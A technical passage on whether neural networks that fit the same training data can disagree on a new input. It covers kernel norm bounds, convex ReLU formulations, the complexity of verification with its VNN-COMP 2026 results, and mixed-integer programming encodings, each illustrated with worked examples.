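A *kernel* k(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are. Its function class contains the weighted sums c₁·k(z, z₁) + c₂·k(z, z₂) + … and their limits. The squared *norm* of such a sum is the total of cᵢcⱼ·k(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all i and j, and a function that fluctuates sharply relative to its kernel has a large norm. Suppose a consistent function must fit the data exactly and have norm at most B.

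Let K be the table of kernel values between training inputs, which we assume is invertible, k_x the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and y the list of targets. The outputs that consistent functions can give on x form the range

k_x·K⁻¹y ± P·√(B² − y·K⁻¹y), where P² = k(x, x) − k_x·K⁻¹k_x.

The centre is the output at x of the consistent function with the smallest norm, and y·K⁻¹y is that function's squared norm. Any other consistent function is this one plus a function g that is 0 at every training input. The squared norm of the sum equals the sum of the two squared norms, so the squared norm of g is at most B² − y·K⁻¹y. The output of g at x is at most P times the norm of g in absolute value.

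With the same two examples and the kernel e^(−|x − z|), the smallest norm is 1.43 and the centre of the range at x = 0.5 is 0.59. If B is 1.5, the range runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so all consistent functions are positive there. If B is 2, it runs from −0.53 to 1.70. Consistent functions begin to disagree on the sign at about B = 1.61, which is 13% above the smallest norm.

The formula is exact for the kernel class and for a network with frozen hidden layers. For the network, the kernel is φ(x)·φ(z), where φ(x) again stands for the features, and the norm is the length of the last layer's weight vector, assuming that layer has no constant. If the hidden layers can also vary, the formula gives only an inner bound on the range, as with the frozen-feature test for linear classifiers.

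*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* shows that gradient descent on a linear model reaches the centre function when all the weights start at 0. Solving Kα = y for a standard set of handwritten digits took under three minutes on a 24-core machine and gave a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from 220 to 390. A sensible B for one kernel may therefore be useless for another, and a smaller norm doesn't always mean a better function.

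A norm can still help to rule out memorised noise. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found that a complexity measure derived from a kernel clearly separates true from random labels on two image collections. Detecting one wrong label is harder, because moving the output at x from the centre m to another value v requires the squared norm to grow by only ((v − m)/P)², however many examples the data contain. When P is large, a bound loose enough to allow the true function may also allow one that is wrong at x.

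### Limiting the weights of a two-layer ReLU network

In a kernel class, the features stay fixed. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a way to let the hidden units vary as well. They study networks with one hidden layer,

f(z) = α₁·max(0, u₁·z) + … + αₘ·max(0, uₘ·z),

where the inputs can include a constant 1 to provide each unit's bias. Define the norm of the network as the sum of |αⱼ| times the length of uⱼ. Half the sum of all squared weights is never smaller than this norm, and the two are equal once we rescale each unit so that |αⱼ| matches the length of uⱼ. A limit on squared weights, the quantity that the common training penalty *weight decay* keeps small, is therefore a limit on the norm.

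Pilanci and Ergen group the hidden units by *activation pattern*, the list of examples on which a unit is active. If two units have the same pattern and their outgoing weights have the same sign, we can merge them by adding their vectors αⱼuⱼ. The outputs on the examples don't change, and the norm doesn't grow, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Each pattern therefore needs at most two units, one with a positive outgoing weight and one with a negative one. The conditions that keep a unit in its pattern are linear inequalities, and the limit on the norm is convex.

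We add x to the data as a row without a target, so that each pattern also records whether the unit is active on x. The output at x is then linear in the unknowns, and two convex programs find its smallest and largest values among networks that fit the data and have norm at most B. If we left x out, merging units could change the answer, because two units that are active on the same training examples may differ on x, with one active and the other not.

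This range is exact for networks with at least n + 2 hidden units. The outputs on the n training inputs and x form a list of n + 1 numbers, and by Carathéodory's theorem, which Pilanci and Ergen use in the same way, any list within the norm limit needs at most n + 2 units, so adding more units doesn't widen the range. For narrower networks, the range is an outer bound.

There is also an agreement certificate. For any numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, every consistent network with norm at most B satisfies

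f(x) ≥ λ₁y₁ + … + λₙyₙ − B·M,

where M is the largest absolute value that max(0, u·x) − Σλᵢ·max(0, u·xᵢ) can take when u has length 1. To prove that the output at x is always positive, we need a suitable list of λs and a proof of the value of M. M concerns a single hidden unit, so the certificate never has to consider combinations of units. If B exceeds the smallest norm that fits the data, convex duality guarantees that well-chosen λs come as close as we like to the true lower end.

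The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the data span r dimensions, N rows have at most 2·[C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, r−1)] patterns, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. With 100 training examples plus x, that is 10,102 patterns for r = 3 and about 4 trillion for r = 10. Pilanci and Ergen's bound on the running time grows like (N/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in the number of examples for a fixed r but exponential in r. The exponent doesn't include the number of hidden units, unlike in the enumeration of Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee.

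*Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the approach to two- and three-layer convolutional networks, where r depends on filter size rather than image size. For a 3 × 3 filter, r = 9, so a bound of the same form would still grow as the 27th power of the number of rows.

Pilanci and Ergen also solve the program with a random sample of the patterns, which often worked better than ordinary training in their experiments. For our purpose, the sample gives an inner bound on the range of outputs at the new input, because each solution is an actual network within the norm limit but the missing patterns might widen the range.

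### Only the smallest norms

We can avoid choosing B by considering only the networks that minimise a stated training objective, or only the consistent networks with the smallest norm, but these networks can still disagree.

*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes all the optimal two-layer ReLU networks for training with weight decay. These networks all give the same outputs on the training examples. For each activation pattern, the data also fix the direction of the unit's incoming weights, so only the sizes of the units can vary. The output on any input is a weighted sum of these sizes. Once solving the convex program has given the directions, two linear programs give the exact range of outputs at x over all optimal networks. Mishkin and Pilanci also give a test for whether all optimal networks compute the same function.

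In experiments, they fitted networks to ten small classification data sets, then searched among the optimal networks for ones that did better or worse on new data. On eight of the ten, the median test accuracies of the best and worst choices differed by at least 14 percentage points. The largest gap, on a data set about horses with colic, was 26 points, from 59% to 85%. Two networks whose accuracies differ by 26 points must give different answers on at least 26% of the test inputs, even though here they have the same training error and norm. One of the searches used the test labels, so the gaps show how much optimal networks can differ, not how much they would differ after ordinary training.

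The strength of the weight decay still has to be chosen. As it shrinks towards zero, the optimal networks approach the consistent networks with the smallest norm. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives the exact range of outputs of these smallest-norm networks when there is a single input. Hanin adds a linear term to the network and penalises neither that term nor the biases, so the smallest-norm networks are the consistent functions whose slope changes least in total.

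Suppose the training examples are (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 2). The lines joining neighbouring examples have slopes −2, 0 and 2, so any function that fits the examples must change its slope by at least 4 in total. A function that is flat between x = 1 and x = 2 achieves this minimum with two bends, and a V that continues down to −1 at x = 1.5 before turning up achieves it with one. At x = 1.5, smallest-norm networks can output any value from −1 to 0, and by Hanin's theorem they can output no other value. To the left of x = 1 and to the right of x = 2, they all follow the straight lines, however far away the input is. At x = 4, for example, they all output 4.

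In general, the smallest-norm networks Hanin studies can disagree between two neighbouring examples only if the lines joining consecutive examples bend the same way at both. Their outputs then lie between the line joining the two examples and the extensions of the lines on either side. Hanin also proves that no smallest-norm network is steeper than the steepest joining line, so all of them belong to the class with that slope limit.

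The agreement at x = 4 depends on taking exactly the smallest norm. If we allow a total slope change of 4.4 instead of 4, a network can bend at the last example, and its output at x = 4 can be anywhere from 3.6 to 4.4. For an input 100 units beyond the last example, the same extra 10% allows outputs up to 40 above or below the line.

A different penalty can remove the remaining disagreement. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) raises the size of each bend to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding them up. One bend of size 4 then adds less to the penalty than two of size 2, so in the example only the V has the smallest penalty, and all the remaining networks output −1 at x = 1.5. The paper proves that for almost every p, the fitting function with the smallest penalty is unique. The networks in such a restricted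 set never disagree, but this follows from the penalty we chose and not from the data alone.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study the case where the targets are labels, requiring an output of at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. There is exactly one smallest-norm function if the norm includes the biases, but generally infinitely many if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that the labels switch at least three times along the line and that the examples' positions satisfy a mild condition.

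Even when there are infinitely many smallest-norm functions, they all assign the same labels. Between neighbouring examples with opposite labels, each function is a straight line that crosses 0 at the midpoint. It crosses 0 nowhere else, so each input gets the label of its nearest training example, except at those midpoints, where there is a tie.

However, training may not end at a smallest-norm function. Drabik and colleagues give a four-example data set where the smallest value of the norm objective is 6, but training a network without a linear term can also stop at consistent solutions with values of 7 and 11. Adding an unpenalized linear term removes these suboptimal stopping points, and every point that satisfies the optimality conditions is then a smallest-norm solution.

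## Verifying one trained network, and why varying the weights is harder

*Verification* means checking whether one trained network, with every weight fixed, has a certain property for every input in a given set. For example, an image classifier might have to keep its label for a photograph when each pixel value changes by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. An input in the set that breaks the property is a *counterexample*. In the disagreement question, by contrast, the input is fixed and the weights vary.

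Verifying one trained network doesn't settle whether other networks that fit the training data agree with it. Both problems involve searching for something that changes a network's answer, and verification tools are mature, but letting the weights vary can make the search much harder.

### Why verification is NP-complete

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. For the search to be in NP, a short counterexample must also exist whenever there is any counterexample. Once we fix which hidden units are active, the first layer's outputs are linear in the input. Each later layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by known weights and adds known constants, so its outputs are linear in the input too. The conditions on the input are therefore linear inequalities, and solving a linear program either finds a counterexample with polynomially many digits or shows that this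 choice of active units allows none.

Suppose we want to verify that the earlier network, max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), never outputs a negative number for x between 0 and 2. If only the first unit is active, x is at most 1 and the output is x, which is never negative. If both are active, x is at least 1 and the output is 3 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 2, so x = 2 is a counterexample.

A network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ possible choices of active units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A faster method might exist, but not for every network unless P equals NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recount that Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017 and that Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021. (Strictly, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. Deciding that the property holds is coNP-complete.)

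The proof of hardness turns a 3-SAT formula, a list of conditions known as clauses, into a network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact construction:

- Each variable p becomes an input. The value of "p is true" is 2·max(0, p − 1/2) − 2·max(0, p − 1), which is 0 up to p = 1/2, rises to 1 at p = 1 and stays there. A mirror-image pair of units gives the value of "p is false", which is 1 up to p = 0 and falls to 0 at p = 1/2.
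- Each clause adds its three values to get a sum s and computes max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which is s capped at 1.
- The output adds up the results of all m clauses.

If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. No other input gives a larger output than the best of these. Suppose we round each input to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false after rounding, its three values were already 0 before rounding, so it adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1. The output therefore reaches m exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

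The flat stretches on either side of 1/2 are essential. If the network used p and 1 − p as the two values, setting every input to 1/2 would give each clause a sum of 3/2, which is capped at 1, so every formula would look satisfiable.

### How far the hardness extends

Having few inputs helps only up to a point. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, so we can search them one by one when ℓ and d are small. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer, so an algorithm that keeps d out of the exponent of n is unlikely. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. They also argue that searching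 the regions is essentially optimal, but their argument relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted a month after their paper.

Keeping the layers narrow doesn't make verification much easier either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each hidden layer. Their proof encodes all the true-or-false choices as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Later layers read the digits one at a time.

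The input can be any real number, however, so the network also has to reject numbers that contain other digits. It does this by repeatedly applying a function that approximates the following rule:

- If x is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, replace it with 4x − 1.
- If x is at least 3/4, replace it with 4x − 3.
- Otherwise, replace it with 1.

The rule removes a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends a number with any other leading digit to 1, where it stays. Starting from 7/16, the rule gives 3/4 and then 0. After n steps, only the 2ⁿ valid codes of length n have reached 0. A ReLU network cannot reproduce the rule's jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network uses very steep slopes there. These slopes let through some invalid numbers, all extremely close to shorter codes, and Bournez and colleagues show that the rest of the network still gives the right answer for those numbers. With one unit per layer,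 verification takes polynomial time. Its complexity is open for two and three units per layer when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy in general, so the difficulty is not limited to networks with precisely tuned weights. In his model, an adversary picks the network, and then every weight and constant receives random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

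The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their m clauses violated by every assignment. The largest output of the corresponding network is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most m/3 − m/30 otherwise. This gap grows in proportion to m, and the total effect of noise at this level is almost always too small to close it, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

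Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-complete even when the network runs in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic, as long as the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. Membership in NP is easier to show here because the input has a limited number of bits, so it can itself serve as the proof, without specifying which units are active. To prove hardness, they use a formula network whose weights and constants are numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which even low-precision arithmetic represents exactly.

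### What verifiers handle in practice

Many real verification problems are far easier than the worst case. Complete verifiers, which can settle every question given enough time, usually start by computing outer bounds on the value of each unit. Suppose a hidden unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 5 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Then z lies between 2 and 8, so the unit is always active and the verifier doesn't need to consider the inactive case. If the bounds on the output don't prove the property, the verifier picks a unit that could be either active or inactive, splits the problem into those cases and computes tighter bounds for each. The running time therefore depends more on how many units remain undecided than on the size of the network.

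*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of such tools. It covers 13 tools from 11 teams, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 3,373 questions, and each tool ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The table shows some of the networks.

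| Benchmark | Task of the network | Weights and constants | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| ViT | classifying small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
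| VGG16 | classifying large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

A question about a large network can be easy. Some of the VGG16 questions, for example, involve changing only a single pixel. The number of undecided units also matters more than the size of the network. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows this by rewriting a network so that every output stays the same but more units are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove.

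The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines them with splitting. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Ladner and colleagues also give success rates for α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, outside the scored contest. With up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, it settled 57,006 of the 60,000 cases, or 95%. For the hardest network, it proved that 60.28% of the images are classified correctly under every allowed change and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true share of such images lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The six networks came from *certified training*, which is meant to make robustness provable. Ordinary networks of the same size may well be harder to verify.

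The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it, but this doesn't work for a claim that no counterexample exists. Two benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. SoundnessBench includes questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the hardness proof.

A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a correct one earns 10. One entrant, SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports that a property holds when none of the outputs it has sampled and optimised violate it. Its sampled range is only an inner bound, so it cannot prove that the property holds, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

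### When the input varies and when the weights vary

| | Verification | Disagreement question |
|---|---|---|
| Given | one network, a set of inputs and a property | an architecture, the training data and one new input |
| Unknown | the input | all the weights and constants |
| Proof that the search succeeded | an input that breaks the property | a network that fits the data and gives the other answer (or, without a trained network, two networks that differ) |
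| Runs of the network to describe | one | one for each training example and one for the new input |
| Conditions once we choose the active units | linear | polynomial in general |

A small network shows where the last row comes from. If its output is v·max(0, w·x + b) + c and the hidden unit is active, the output simplifies to vwx + vb + c. With the weights fixed at v = 2, w = 3, b = −1 and c = 0, this is 6x − 2, which is linear in the unknown x. If instead the input is fixed at x = 5 and the weights are unknown, the output is 5vw + vb + c, which contains the products vw and vb of unknowns. With one hidden layer and one output, rescaling the units removes these products, but with several outputs or layers it generally doesn't.

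Verifying one trained network does not show whether other networks that fit the training data agree with it. Suppose training produced max(0, x) in the earlier example, where the network has two hidden units and must output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A verifier can prove that this network's output is above 1/2 for every x between 1.5 and 2.5. But the earlier witness, max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), also fits the data and outputs −1 at x = 2.

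### Tiny changes to the weights are enough

Wurm's Theorem 6.4 isolates the effect of varying the weights. Each weight may take any value in its own interval, because a bit flip can change a stored weight and analogue chips reproduce every weight only approximately. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights in these intervals and some allowed input produce an output that satisfies given linear conditions, such as conditions that define unsafe outputs.

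Wurm proves that this problem is ∃R-complete for networks of *identity units*, which output their weighted sums unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function, and one linear program verifies it. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that training is also ∃R-complete for some ReLU networks, but Wurm's result involves neither ReLUs nor a training set. Multiplying unknown weights by the unknown values of earlier units is enough to make the problem ∃R-hard.

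The proof starts from the same kinds of equation that Abrahamsen and colleagues used, a + b = c and a·b = 1, but restricts each unknown to a given interval between 1/2 and 2. Wurm builds a network whose only input is always 1.

- *Variables.* For each unknown a, a unit receives the input through a weight that can take any value in a's interval. The input is 1, so the unit outputs the weight itself, and we can treat this output as a.
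- *Sums.* The equation a + b = c is already a linear condition on the values of three units.
- *Products.* For a·b = 1, we add a weight q with the same interval as b and use it on two connections. One runs from the input to a new unit o, so o = q. The other runs from the unit for a to a new unit m, so m = q·a. We then require o = b and m = 1. The first condition forces q to equal b, and the second then states that a·b = 1.

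For example, a = 1.25 and b = 0.8 satisfy the conditions with q = 0.8, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. With a = 1.25 and b = 0.9, the condition o = b forces q = 0.9, so m = 1.125 and the conditions fail. The extra connection to o is needed because the conditions can refer only to the values of units, and this connection gives o the value of q.

Adding the condition b + b = a forces a to be √2, as before, so even a network with three adjustable weights and no nonlinear units may need irrational weights.

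Every unit in the construction has a positive value, so ReLU units would give the same outputs as the identity units, and the theorem holds for them too. The problem also remains ∃R-complete if the intervals are narrowed so that no weight can move by more than 1/Pᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant.

Soltanalian also changes the weights slightly, but he draws the noise once and then asks an ordinary verification question about the resulting network. In Wurm's problem, the search chooses the weights.

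### What the theorem leaves open

The construction uses q on two connections. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, but in an ordinary fully connected network, each connection has its own weight. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if every weight has its own interval and appears on only one connection, and how hard it is if only a single weight can vary.

Fitting several examples is a form of weight sharing, so the open case without sharing does not cover the disagreement question, even for fully connected networks. To write the question as one system of conditions, we place copies of the network side by side, one for each training example and one for the new input, and require all the copies to have the same weights. With 10,000 training examples, each weight appears in 10,001 places. If we also confine each weight to an interval, the result is a special case of Wurm's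 problem with a great deal of sharing.

A special case can be easier than the general problem, so this observation doesn't prove that the disagreement question is hard. The proof for two-output ReLU networks comes from the training results of Bertschinger and colleagues, which do not confine the weights to small intervals. Wurm's theorem suggests that restricting the search to weights close to a trained network's may not make it easier, but his networks don't come with a known setting that satisfies the conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover the trained-network form.

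### Why verifiers cannot simply treat weights as unknowns

Many complete verifiers can express their problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If the weights are also variables, the constraints contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

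A cleverer translation cannot avoid this in general unless NP equals ∃R. Deciding whether a mixed-integer linear program has a solution is in NP, because any program with a solution has one with polynomially many digits. If a polynomial-time algorithm could translate every case of Wurm's problem into such a program, an ∃R-complete problem would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. The same argument applies to the data-only disagreement question for fully connected ReLU networks with three inputs and two outputs, which is also ∃R-complete.

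Some classes of networks still have such a translation. The disagreement question is in NP for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a polynomial-size program exists for them. The same is true of ReLU networks whose weights come from a finite list. For the general problem, Wurm points to methods from polynomial optimisation, such as dividing the weight intervals into smaller pieces and bounding the output on each.

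### Checking whether two given networks are equivalent

Like the disagreement question, equivalence checking compares two networks, but it fixes the weights of both and asks whether they give the same output on every input. The unknown is the input, as in verification. For ReLU networks, equivalence checking is coNP-complete.

The formula network gives a short proof that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is hard. Let M be its output for a formula with m clauses. The network max(0, M − (m − 1)) outputs 1 on any assignment that satisfies all the clauses, and outputs 0 everywhere if there is none. So the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. The problem is in coNP because, if two networks differ on some input, a list of the units active in each network on that input is a short proof that they differ, which we can check by solving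 a linear program.

Even if two consistent networks are equivalent, other consistent networks may disagree with them. The networks max(0, x) and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) both fit the two training examples above. If the label depends on whether the output reaches 1/2, both networks switch labels only at x = 1/2, so they label every input alike. But the third network, max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), also fits the examples and gives x = 2 the other label.

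Finding a difference is more informative, because any input on which two consistent networks give different answers belongs to the disagreement region. Existing verification tools can search for such inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that the competition adopted in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks at once.

Wurm also studies watermark removal, which is closer to the disagreement question. A *watermark* is a set of key inputs whose unusual outputs identify a network's owner. The attacker wants a network with at most s units that matches the original everywhere in a region of ordinary inputs but gives a different output on at least one key. If we replace the region with a finite training set and use a single key, we get the trained-network form of the disagreement question, with exact fitting and a limit on size.

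Checking a candidate network against a finite training set takes one run per example, but comparing it with another network over a whole region is an equivalence check, which is coNP-complete. Wurm therefore shows only that watermark removal is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and this result requires the new network's weights to have a limited number of digits.

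## Mixed-integer programming: exact answers for small or quantised networks

The disagreement question can be translated efficiently into a mixed-integer linear program for some classes of ReLU networks, but not for all of them unless NP equals ∃R. A general-purpose solver can then, in principle, find a witness or prove that none exists. In practice, this has worked only for small networks and at most a few hundred training examples.

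### The program

Suppose a trained network f0 gives the new input x one of two labels, and let s be the other label, written as +1 or −1. The variables are the weights and constants of an unknown network f with the same architecture, which labels an input by the sign of its output. The program is:

- maximise s·f(x)
- subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ m for every training example i.

Here m is a small positive number, included because solvers cannot handle strict inequalities. If the maximum is above 0, some consistent network gives x the label s. If it is below 0, every consistent network agrees with f0 on x. In the data-only form, we solve the program once for each label.

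As before, each training example and the new input get their own copy of the network, and all copies share the same weights. Each copy has a variable for the value of every hidden unit.

### Encoding a ReLU unit

Let z be the weighted sum that a ReLU unit receives on one example, and let a = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose we know that z lies between L and U, with L below 0 and U above it. We add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and require:

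- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ z − L(1 − δ)
- a ≤ Uδ.

If δ = 1, the conditions force a = z, so z cannot be negative. If δ = 0, they force a = 0, so z cannot be positive. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) describes this encoding for trained networks, and Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues use it for training in *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025).

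The bounds L and U have to be correct. If some consistent network has a weighted sum above U, the constraints exclude that network, and the solver may report agreement when there is none. Very wide bounds are safe but slow the search. Solvers begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which allows a to be larger than max(0, z). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, a can then reach 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and 50 with bounds of −100 and 100.

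In verification, such bounds settle many units in advance, so those units need no δ. This doesn't happen when the weights are variables. If every weight and constant can lie anywhere between −B and B, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and constant changes z to −z, so every unit is undecided on every example at the start. The bounds also widen with depth. For an image of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, with B = 1, the first hidden layer's bounds are −785 and 785. If that layer has 100 units, the second layer's bounds are −78,501 and 78,501.

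The encoding needs some limit B on the weights, so an answer of "no" covers only the networks within that limit.

### Where the program stops being linear

In the first hidden layer, each weight multiplies a known input value. From the second layer on, each weight multiplies the output of a hidden unit, which is another variable, so the constraints are no longer linear.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, we can avoid these products by rescaling every outgoing weight to +1 or −1. The order of the units doesn't matter, so we only have to try each possible number of positive outgoing weights. With k hidden units, this gives k + 1 mixed-integer linear programs.

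For other networks, we can remove a product exactly if one of its factors must be 0 or 1. Suppose δ is 0 or 1 and a lies between l and u. To make a new variable v equal to δ·a, we require:

- lδ ≤ v ≤ uδ
- a − u(1 − δ) ≤ v ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the first line gives v = 0. If δ = 1, the second gives v = a. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to quantised networks, whose weights come from a short list of values. For example, a 3-bit weight between −4 and 3 can be written as −4 + δ₀ + 2δ₁ + 4δ₂, where each δ is 0 or 1. Its product with a is −4a + v₀ + 2v₁ + 4v₂, where vᵢ = δᵢa, which is linear in the variables.

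Threshold hidden units output only two values, so the weights don't have to be integers. Bah and Kurtz use this in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* to write training as a mixed-integer linear program with continuous or integer weights, as long as the weights are bounded.

With real weights and ReLU units in a deeper network, both factors of each product w·a vary continuously. Solvers usually replace the product with a variable v and four linear inequalities that hold whenever v = w·a but also allow other values. If w lies between −1 and 1 and a between 0 and 10, then at w = 0 and a = 5 the inequalities allow v to be anything from −5 to 5, although the true product is 0. *Spatial branch and bound* splits the range of w or a into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Halving the range of w halves the largest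 possible error. The error may never reach zero, so the solver stops once the error is within a set tolerance.

If a solver finds a network with 3-bit weights that fits the training data and disagrees on the new input, this also proves disagreement for the real-weight class, because 3-bit weights are real numbers. If the solver proves that no such 3-bit network exists, there may still be one with real weights.

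### How large the program gets

For a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and 1,000 training examples, the mixed-integer program needs 100,000 binary variables, one for each unit on each example, plus 100 for the new input. Verifying a network that is already trained needs at most 100, because the program encodes each unit only once.

Quantised weights add more variables. Suppose the 100 hidden units feed ten outputs through 8-bit weights. Each of the 8,000 weight bits needs a product variable for each of the 1,000 training examples, which makes 8 million variables, though they don't have to be whole numbers. *Training Binarized Neural Networks using MIP and CP* (Toro Icarte, Illanes and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on 14 million images would take about 9.9 trillion whole-number variables.

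Many of the solutions are also duplicates. Reordering 100 hidden units gives about 10¹⁵⁸ weight settings that compute the same function, and a solver may have to rule out each of them separately. Ataei and colleagues reduce this repetition by requiring the units in each layer to be in decreasing order of their summed incoming weights.

### Reading the solver's output

Solvers use *branch and bound*. They drop the requirement that the δ variables be 0 or 1 and solve the resulting linear program, whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. Then they pick a δ, set it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and bound each branch again, keeping the best network found. The upper bound falls and the best score rises until they meet, but the search often settles the disagreement question earlier.

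| Solver's report | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A network with a score above 0 | Consistent networks disagree on x |
| An upper bound below 0 | All consistent networks within the weight limit agree on x |
| A best score below 0 and an upper bound above 0 | Nothing yet |
| No solution exists | No network within the weight limit fits the data |

In the earlier example, a network with one input and two hidden units must output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The trained network max(0, x) outputs 2 at x = 2, and we ask whether another network that fits both points outputs less than 1/2 there. The score is 1/2 minus the output at x = 2. Each hidden unit's weight and constant must lie between −3 and 3, and the constant added at the output is unbounded.

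| Positive outgoing weights | Highest score | A network that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, 3x − 3) |
| 1 | 1.5 | max(0, x) − max(0, 3x − 3) |
| 2 | −1.5 | max(0, x) |

Either of the top two rows proves disagreement. Suppose the solver is still working on the top row and has found only 2 − max(0, 2 − x), which scores −1.5. Before any splitting, the linear program gives an upper bound of 10.5. The highest score could be anywhere between −1.5 and 10.5, so stopping here would not settle the question, although the true answer is "yes".

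Lowering the limit from 3 to 0.9 changes the answer to "no". No single unit can then change its output by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so both units must help raise the network's output. A ReLU unit with one input only ever rises or only ever falls, so neither unit can lower the network's output beyond x = 1. The output at x = 2 is therefore at least 1, and the highest score is −0.5.

Running a witness on the training examples and on x also catches rounding errors, which matter because solvers accept very slight violations of the constraints. A "no" is harder to check because each final branch of the search needs its own list of multipliers to prove agreement, and there may be millions of branches. For a linear classifier, one short list is enough.

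### What solvers have trained

Few experiments have used a solver on the disagreement question itself, but several have tested the consistency problem, which is the same search without the new input. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained *binarised* networks, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and threshold units that output −1 or 1. They drew 100 small training sets from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten sets at each of ten sizes from 10 to 100 images. Each method had two hours per set to find a network that labelled every image correctly. The table shows how many of the ten sets each method solved, using hidden layers of 16 units.

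| Images | Mixed-integer program, one hidden layer | Constraint programming, one hidden layer | Mixed-integer program, two hidden layers | Constraint programming, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
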